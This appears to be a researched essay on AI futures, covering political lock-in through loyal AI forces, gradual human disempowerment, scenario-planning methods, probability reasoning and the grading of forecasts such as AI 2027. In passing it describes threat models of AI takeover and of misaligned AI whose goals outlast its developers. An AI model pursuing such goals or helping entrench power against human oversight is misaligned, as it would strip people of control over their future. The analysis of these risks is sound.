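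Rulers don't need all this technology at the beginning. If they can hold on for ten years, they may use that time to prepare for the next twenty, and those twenty to prepare for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity." The table compares two governments that start with a 2% chance of losing power each year, one whose risk never changes and one that halves its yearly risk every decade.

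| Years in power | Chance of lasting that long at a constant risk | Chance if the risk halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 68% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 67% |

A historian couldn't tell the two governments apart after ten years, yet one will almost certainly fall, while the other, which keeps halving its risk of falling, has a two-in-three chance of never falling. History is therefore weaker evidence about lock-in than it seems, because no earlier government had a way to keep halving its risk.

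Longer lives might help rulers stay in power, though perhaps not much. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would have ruled for only about four more years without ageing, evidently because most lost power in some other way. Immortality would matter more for a ruler whose AI soldiers had already made coups and uprisings hopeless. Such a ruler might also be able to design the next generation of citizens, most of whom could be AI, to approve of the regime, so they wouldn't need to be monitored.

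MacAskill, a leading defender of the view that early conditions can persist, expects events this century to settle only about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be. He attributes most of that third to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. These estimates are his judgement and don't come from a model.

### Why early conditions might fade

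Competition could erode any value that puts its holders at a disadvantage. Suppose two states begin with equal economies. One reinvests nearly everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends more on its citizens and grows by 8%. After a century of peace, the first economy is $(1.10/1.08)^{100} \approx 6.3$ times as large as the second, and the second state's share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 14%. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that democracies could lose a contest like this, because authoritarian governments may be able to save more and ignore environmental rules.

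Competition puts more pressure on some values than on others, though. A state that wants to build cathedrals in a thousand years can reinvest as much as its most ruthless rival until then, while a state that wants its citizens to live well this year has to spend some of its resources now. Among many competitors, the goals most likely to survive are therefore those that can be postponed, and these may have little to do with what the first developer wanted.

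The AI systems might also drift. They have to keep learning to be useful, and what they learn could change their goals or the meaning of the words that describe those goals. For example, an AI charged with preserving democracy might serve a country where some citizens are digital and can copy themselves a thousand times before an election. Its makers may never have told it whether each copy gets a vote. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest running several unchanged copies of the original AI, giving them the facts in different orders and comparing their answers. An institution that feared drift above all could even halt research in philosophy and technology, but this is realistic only if it has no serious rivals or they have all agreed to stop too, since it would fall behind any rival that kept going.

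Values that fail to drift can also be a problem. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model mathematically how a population's norms develop when people use AI heavily. They warn that values could become locked in if alignment doesn't adapt to changing norms. The values held when transformative AI arrives could then persist without anybody trying to preserve them, because developers trained AI on the opinions of that time and never updated it. A mathematical model can show that this is possible, but it would happen only if developers, who now update their systems often, stopped doing so.

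People could revolt, but this remedy is much better before a government automates its security forces than afterwards, because human soldiers might refuse to fire and AI soldiers would remove that risk. Rebels who win may also be just as keen as the old government to make their power permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects serious conflict before AI reaches full strength, because people act on what they think is coming. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to. Fear of AI could produce mass movements and countermovements, and either could change who controls the technology or stop it for a time. He doesn't estimate how likely this is.

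Outside shocks have ended many regimes whose leaders meant them to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because other countries defeated it. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but Finnveden and his co-authors wonder whether it would be more vulnerable to hackers. If every police robot on Earth ran similar software, one flaw could disable all of them, but if there were many governments using different software, it would probably disable only some.

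Early differences could also disappear through agreement. If people with different values tend to reach similar conclusions after enough thought, who built AI first may not matter much in the end. Finnveden and his co-authors allow for this, but it would happen only if those in power were willing to keep thinking and change their minds. MacAskill doubts that a dictator would reflect much, because he would have nobody to persuade and no need to hear opposing views.

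### Losing influence without a winner

Most of these arguments suggest that competition among many developers is the best way to keep long-run options open. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same competition could end with humans permanently losing influence. In this account, nobody seizes power, and AI doesn't have to improve suddenly or plot against anyone.

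One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms make what people want because people have earned the money to buy it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does all this work better, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its army may fall behind its rivals. People then gradually lose both income and control over decisions. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be like an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their work.

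People might get richer during much of the time they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people live well but decide less and less, from an absolute loss, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Someone who looked only at living standards might notice nothing wrong until the absolute loss began, and by then people would have few means of resisting.

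Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and sharing them out would move the problem to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for revenue, so they would have to trust it to keep paying. Companies would also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax.

People may find it hard to regain influence once they lose it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that if the abilities of human institutions fell below some threshold, no government would pay to train people to govern again, because that training would compete for money with AI that already does the job better. The idea is speculative, and nobody knows where such a threshold would be. Studies of today's chatbot users don't settle how hard recovery would be either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026)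 examines disempowerment in real conversations, such as users coming away with distorted beliefs, but treats it as less permanent and less deeply built into society than the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they show a society sliding toward disaster with hardly any opposition, which doesn't fit the history of technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, but they argue that anyone who resists will lose ground to those who don't. If so, I would expect a boycott of AI by one firm to fail. A national strike could succeed, but only while the country still runs on human work. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong for the early years of a slow transition and much weaker for the later ones.

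If Kulveit and colleagues are right, which developer came first would matter little in the long run, because all developers face the same pressure. Spreading AI among many developers would protect the world from a single ruler, but people would still suffer a lasting loss of influence over their future.

### Three starting points over a century

The three cases below combine assumptions about developers, speed and date. None of them leads to a single outcome.

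| Starting point | What could last a century | How | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, fast | The rule and values of whoever controlled the first system | Loyal AI police and soldiers, with no outside rival | Misaligned AI, a revolt before automation is complete, or a ruler who changes course |
| A few states, slow | Each state's form of government, and perhaps the balance between them | AI loyal to each government, and treaties that AI enforces | War, cheating or unequal growth |
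| Many developers, late | A loss of human influence, whoever is ahead | Competition to replace people | Resistance while people still have bargaining power, or an agreement to limit competition |

With one developer and a fast takeoff, the developer's identity matters most, because a few people's choices could govern everyone. Those people would also have little time to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

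A hasty choice need not be permanent, because the ruler could lock in only a few basic rights and regular elections and leave the rest to later voters. If transformative AI arrives early, the present matters more in this case, since the officials and constitution of 2028 would be the ones with a chance of lasting. But if the developer fails to align its AI, the AI's goals will last instead. Whether the company was American or Chinese may then matter little, unless one of them would have been more careful.

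In a slow takeoff, a few states would have more time to learn how to inspect one another's AI, and for a treaty to become established. Suppose each of three states has a 67% chance of lasting a century, the figure in the earlier table for a government with a falling risk. If their fates are independent, there is about a 30% chance ($0.67^3$) that all three last and about a 96% chance that at least one does. A writer could reasonably assume that at least one of the original governments survives to 2140, but it would be rash to assume that the original balance of power does. The real figures could differ from these because war makes the fates of states depend on one another.

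Rivalry could also push people out of government in this case, starting with the armed forces, where having humans in the chain of command slows everything down. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Such an agreement would keep officers who can refuse orders, which would preserve some chance of changing the government later. Unequal growth would strain the agreement. If one state's share had fallen from 50% to 14%, its partner might no longer see any reason to honour terms it had accepted as an equal, unless AI enforcement compelled it to.

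The world of 2140 is least likely to be run according to the first developer's values if many developers build transformative AI and it arrives late. Institutions would have had longer to adapt, and the moral views of 2050 would shape the technology more than today's. But having many developers may only delay lock-in. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually do so. At 0.5% a year, the chance is 39% after a century and 92% after five centuries.

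People could lower that yearly chance by agreeing to limit the competition that pushes them out, for example by reserving certain decisions for humans. The agreement would have to bind everyone and last as long as the temptation to break it, so it would also be a form of lock-in. Finnveden and his co-authors think such a lock-in could be worth having if it could be changed only in a few approved ways, such as by a democratic vote.

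## Combining the assumptions into scenarios and checking them

A writer could choose many starting points besides one fast developer, a few slow states and many late developers. If development is either concentrated or widespread, takeoff either fast or slow, and arrival either early or late, there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number, so ten questions in total give 1,024. That is too many stories to write, so a writer has to decide which combinations make sense and which of those are worth writing about.

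### From 32 combinations to five stories

The UK Government Office for Science has twice combined assumptions about AI into scenarios. In 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, it picked five important and highly uncertain factors: how capable AI would become, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

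The office then compared each outcome with every other one to find pairs that couldn't plausibly occur together. This shortens the list efficiently because each incompatible pair rules out all eight combinations that contain it. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

The experts voted for variety, so the five stories don't show which futures are likely. The experts might have chosen only one of two similar futures even if both were very likely, and they could have chosen an unlikely future because it was different. The fact that AI progress slows in two of the five 2026 stories therefore doesn't mean that a slowdown has a 40% chance.

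For the June 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, since people could use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. That made six uncertainties. The office also replaced the two extremes with a scale from 1 to 5, which allows $5^6 = 15,625$ combinations, and again wrote five stories. It added a new one, "Augmented Growth," to balance risks with opportunities.

The scale is relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030, so a score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than today's. The stories "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both have that score. "Slow Burn" scores 3 for access and 4 for security, and in it defenders generally keep up with attackers. "Open Frontier" scores 5 for access and 2 for security, and in it attackers are usually ahead. An official can test a policy against both stories to see how much its success depends on who has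 access to AI.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wide access, though, because progress slows for different reasons in the two scenarios. In "Slow Burn," developers run short of computing power and specialised data and reach the limits of current designs. In "Open Frontier," a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. If the policy fails only in "Open Frontier," the cause may be the conflict rather than wide access.

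The office generally assumes that people adopt AI more as it becomes more capable, though it acknowledges that they might not. As a result, none of its five stories describes very capable AI that most organisations hardly use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to that for many years, so an official who relies on the stories would miss a future that serious researchers consider likely.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

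The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a similar method between August 2024 and April 2025. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions with definite thresholds, such as whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold and whether any developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. The Centre left out job losses because it considers them largely a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, whereas the British office made them one of its six uncertainties.

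Nine such questions give $2^9 = 512$ combinations. A single rule that excludes one pair of answers removes a quarter of them, or 128. One of the Centre's rules excludes an escalating, state-backed race between the United States and China unless AI can already automate research. The Centre reasons that governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This is doubtful because governments also act on what they expect. The United States imposed its first chip controls in 2022, long before AI could automate much research.

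The Centre also left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It says it did this because worlds with misuse are more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of stories, not because the omitted worlds are unlikely. A combination's absence from the final set is therefore no evidence against it.

The remaining combinations formed about ten groups, which the Centre developed into five scenarios with two endings each. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges the five by speed of progress and concentration of development, though the placement is approximate. The table includes the initial growth rate of the largest training run in each scenario. Growth slows later in all five.

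| Scenario | What happens | Initial yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow roles | 2.5-fold |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | 3-fold |
| Diplomacy | Alarming incidents lead governments to cooperate | 3.25-fold |
| Arms Race | The United States and China back rival projects | 3.25-fold |
| Takeoff | AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence | 3.5-fold |

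The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses a concentration axis that runs from a single dominant developer to many competing ones. In its "Big AI" scenario, five companies share the market but all are American, so development is far more concentrated by country than by firm. A single axis can't show both kinds of concentration, and RAND's eight futures have the same problem.

Speed and concentration also don't determine how a scenario ends. In "Plateau," a leading company bets in 2027 on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model, and the outcome is worse if the run succeeds. In that case, an open-weight developer matches the new model four months later, a research group removes the safeguards from the open-weight model, and a wave of automated hacking follows. If the run disappoints, investors leave, but people have time to adapt and AI becomes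 an ordinary, widely available tool.

The Centre asked 20 experts to review the drafts, and some of their objections changed the endings. It had first assumed that an arms race would lead to war. Reviewers argued that the rivals might act more cautiously and remain in a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings. The correction was useful because a combination of assumptions can pass every consistency check and still lead to several outcomes.

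### One story with a fork

AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* forward in time as a single story and then branched it, rather than starting with a list of combinations. The scenario was the promised sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 story. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year after that story, which limited what he could say in public, and he founded AI Futures Project after leaving in 2024.

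Writing forward exposes problems that a grid can hide. A grid might combine a fast takeoff with an international treaty, which are compatible in principle, but a writer describing each month would notice that the takeoff lasts five months and that governments have never negotiated such a treaty in less than several years. The writer then has to start the negotiations earlier, lengthen the takeoff or drop the treaty. The Centre for Future Generations recognised this advantage. It drafted each of its scenarios year by year and lists *What 2026 looks like* among its models.

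Branching scenarios are limited because their branches share everything before the fork. In *AI 2027*, the branches separate when people at the leading company have to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be misaligned. By then, the story already includes an early arrival, a fast takeoff and an American leader. Reading both endings is a good way to think about that one decision but a poor way to test a long-term strategy, because a policy that works in both may still fail if AI arrives in 2040 in a dozen countries.

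### Assumptions that go together

A planner who wants probabilities can't simply multiply the chance of each assumption. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a fast takeoff and a 50% chance that development is concentrated. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$. But a fast takeoff makes it harder for followers to keep up. If concentration is 80% likely given a fast takeoff, the chance of both is

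$$0.4 \times 0.8 = 32\%$$

The other combinations change too, since concentration must still have a 50% chance overall.

| Combination | If independent | If fast takeoff favours concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and concentrated | 20% | 32% |
| Fast and widespread | 20% | 8% |
| Slow and concentrated | 30% | 18% |
| Slow and widespread | 30% | 42% |

The chance of a fast takeoff with many developers falls from 20% to 8% once the two assumptions are no longer treated as independent, although neither original forecast has changed. A planner who assumed independence would prepare too much for that world and too little for one with a single dominant developer. Ruling out a combination as inconsistent is the extreme case, because it sets the chance to zero.

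The error grows as the list of assumptions gets longer. Suppose there is also a 30% chance of an early arrival, which would raise the chance of a fast takeoff from 40% to 60%. If concentration is still 80% likely given an early arrival and a fast takeoff, the chance of all three is $0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 14\%$. Multiplying the three separate chances gives $0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 6\%$, less than half as much.

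The numbers are invented, and estimating real ones would take a lot of work. A full set of probabilities requires 31 separate estimates for five yes-or-no uncertainties and 511 for nine. Neither the British office nor the Centre attempted this. The Centre considered giving likelihoods but chose to focus on what each future would involve and which decisions could lead there. That is reasonable for a workshop, but a government with a limited budget must decide how much to spend on each possibility, so it ends up making its own rough estimates.

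### Too much detail and too many steps

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though every future that includes both events also includes the break. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

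Scenarios about AI have the same effect on readers. "China blockades Taiwan, Washington merges its AI companies, and the merged project builds transformative AI in 2029" may sound more plausible than "a government project builds transformative AI in 2029." The first scenario must be less likely, because the merged project is only one way a government could build transformative AI that year.

The opposite mistake is to list many steps, multiply their chances and treat the result as the chance of the outcome. A well-known example is the 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and estimated the chance of each of ten conditions, given that the earlier ones held.

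| Condition by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
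| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. That year's survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047, which implies a chance not far below 50% by 2043. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a more than hundredfold gap.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for dependence in principle, because each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. In practice, it is hard to imagine all the ways one success would help with the next. A world that already has AI able to learn faster than people would have much better researchers working on chips and robots, and investors would be very eager to fund them. Suppose this raises the second to fifth chances to 70%, 50%, 80% and 70%. The final figure becomes 4.4%, or 11 times as high, though no single estimate has risen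 by much more than a factor of three.

A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%. If each step also has a backup method that works half the time when the first fails, each step's chance rises to 90% and the overall chance to $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. The 11% is the chance of one particular route, so it fits a detailed scenario but understates the chance that transformative AI will arrive by any route.

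Anyone who multiplies a long list of probabilities should check that each step is necessary. Robots were necessary under Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition because most physical work needs them, but an AI that could double the rate of technological progress might need far fewer. Similarly, a war would count as a derailment only if it delayed AI past 2043, which a two-year interruption in the 2030s might not do.

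### How much weight to give an early arrival

The most likely scenario doesn't necessarily deserve the most preparation. Ord compares officials who pick a convenient arrival date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also thinks waiting for better evidence would be a mistake, because the uncertainty probably won't go away until transformative AI is about to arrive. He recommends that governments, universities and charities hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify.

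But Ord doesn't want people to give up on slow projects. He thinks a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. So a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to arrive after that. The same is true of other projects that take that long to pay off, such as training students. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they consider when AI might arrive.

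A forecaster who replied to Ord thinks most people should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early, because their work would achieve more in that case. Fewer people are working on the problem now, and the forecaster thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, so there is more to gain by reducing the danger. The weight that early arrival should get in planning then depends on both its probability and how much an hour of work achieves if AI arrives early rather than late. The table gives this weight as a share of the total.

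| Chance of early arrival | Work counts equally | Work counts twice as much if early | Work counts four times as much if early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

The first row uses Ord's probability. The second uses the other forecaster's 50%, though that is his probability for full automation of AI research, which could come before transformative AI. In the top-left cell, a book that only helps if AI arrives late has to be 1.25 times as valuable as a quick project that helps either way. In the bottom-right cell, it has to be five times as valuable. So two people who agree about how good a book would be can still disagree about whether to write it.

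Effort counts for more in dangerous worlds, but only up to a point. If AI were almost certain to cause a catastrophe within two years, most projects would achieve very little. Another reader thinks more people should work on delaying AI, because researchers are less likely to finish aligning it in time if it arrives early. The reader also disputes Ord's impression that people in the field already hedge heavily against an early arrival, arguing that much of their research on other problems would take too long to help.

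The forecaster thinks the best argument against his own view is that work to improve the long-run future, beyond preventing a catastrophe, may achieve more if AI arrives late. He doubts this but is very unsure. If early institutions can last for centuries, as MacAskill thinks they might, a decade spent designing better ones could be extremely valuable, but only if AI arrives late enough to allow it.

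A single researcher may have to choose between a quick project and a slow one, but a government can fund both. The first million pounds it spends on an area usually achieves more than the hundredth, so even a government that gives early arrival 80% of the weight has good reason to support some slow projects.

### When to revise a plan

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives. For governments, these include technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for talking to other countries. Sarma and colleagues warn that almost any level of spending can be justified by the argument, often made by supporters of early preparation, that doing too little could be disastrous while doing too much merely wastes money. Premature regulation also does harm that is hard to see, since nobody can count the inventions that people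 never pursued.

Other measures make sense only if AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. For these, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose observable triggers for reassessing their assumptions. Their two examples are AI systems that complete weeks-long software projects on their own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise any scenario that assumes a late arrival.

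The first trigger shows that a good trigger is hard to write. The Government Office for Science reports that, by February 2026, the best models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. A three-week project takes about 120 working hours, which is 3.3 doublings more. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, AI would reach that point around March 2027. But Redwood Research estimates that in February 2026 AI had already passed it on tasks that are easy to check, and was much further from it on a company's ordinary work. If officials adopted this trigger without specifying the tasks, they could argue for years about whether AI had met it.

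Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues want planners to organise regular reviews around indicators, with people still deciding what to do. This avoids overreacting to a misleading test score, but it also lets officials postpone a difficult decision at every review. A sensible compromise is to commit in advance to holding the reviews but not to their outcomes.

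The right trigger also depends on the policy. Governments need to know whether an AI can help design a dangerous pathogen before its developer releases the AI, so test results should trigger security measures. Help for displaced workers can wait for actual job losses, but the system for delivering it takes years to build and has to exist before those losses occur.

They also recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is under different decisions. For example, a government could ask how likely a Chinese developer is to be within six months of the frontier in 2029 if the United States keeps its chip controls, and how likely if it drops them. Answers of 40% and 70% would suggest that the controls matter a great deal, while 55% and 58% would suggest that they hardly matter. But a gap between the answers wouldn't prove that the controls caused it. Washington might keep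 them only if China was already far behind, and forecasters would then give a low figure even if the controls did nothing. The question should therefore compare two decisions made in otherwise similar circumstances.

### Grading *AI 2027*

People can check a scenario with dated predictions long before its final year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Across quantitative measures, including benchmark scores, company revenues and valuations, and how much AI speeds up research, AI progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group later put the figure nearer 75%.

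One benchmark illustrates what such a percentage means. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. In April 2025, when the best published score was about 70%, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% at the end of September, a month late, and called this remarkably close. But the prediction required a gain of 15 points in five months, or three a month. The actual gain was 12 points in six months, or two a month, which is a third slower than predicted.

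Some of the measures are much weaker than a benchmark score. AI Futures Project gave just 17% for "uplift," or how much AI speeds up research. The group explains in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The original estimate was too high because the group hadn't known about a METR study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. It now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally believed it was at the start of the year.

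A wrong starting point can greatly distort measured progress. In an invented example, the story has uplift rising from 1.1 to 1.3, but it really rises from 1.0 to 1.12. Measured from the story's starting point, uplift has risen by 0.02 of the predicted 0.2, or 10% of the expected progress. Measured from the true starting point, it has risen by 0.12, or 60%. A low score like this is therefore due more to the old measurement error than to the speed of AI.

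Averages can also hide differences. The group's score for company finances was 80%, but revenues were ahead of the scenario and valuations were behind it. Revenues later moved further ahead. To judge whether AI companies can afford the next generation of data centres, it is better to look at the two figures separately.

*AI 2027* has AI taking over the work of the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continued at a constant 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months, until autumn 2027. But most of the scenario's acceleration comes later, when AI is doing the research, so slower progress in 2025 is evidence that takeoff would start later and only weak evidence about how fast it would be.

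Even if every prediction for 2025 came true, that wouldn't show which ending is more likely. Suppose a reader thinks that, if the story is right up to the point where the endings split, the "race" ending has a 60% chance and the "slowdown" ending 40%. Both endings follow from the same 2025, with the same benchmark scores, so a perfect match would leave those chances unchanged.

A correct forecast of AI's pace doesn't confirm a scenario's geopolitical predictions either. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is ahead of its rivals, and China steals its model. AI could improve at the predicted pace while several companies share the lead, as they did in the spring of 2026. The predictions about rivals, theft and government control each need to be checked separately.

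Another forecast has already shown that technical and political predictions can differ in accuracy. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's major predictions against evidence from mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade. This affects the essay's geopolitical argument, because a country that can download a strong model is harder to leave behind. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

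AI Futures Project graded its own work and, to its credit, published an unflattering figure. Sarma and colleagues still recommend that groups other than the original modellers test influential forecasts. Readers also need other forecasts to compare the score with. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025, but AI experts and professional forecasters underestimated progress on several benchmarks in an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, provides a better comparison for 2025 because it checks forecasts that many people submitted in the same survey.

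Scenarios without probabilities are harder to grade, but readers can still check their dated events. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau," progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which hasn't happened. In "Big AI," Chinese companies are more than a year behind American ones by early 2027. The lags measured in 2026 were well under a year, so the gap would have to widen quickly. Neither result rules out a later plateau or a longer American lead, but the opening years of both scenarios would need rewriting before anyone used them for planning.
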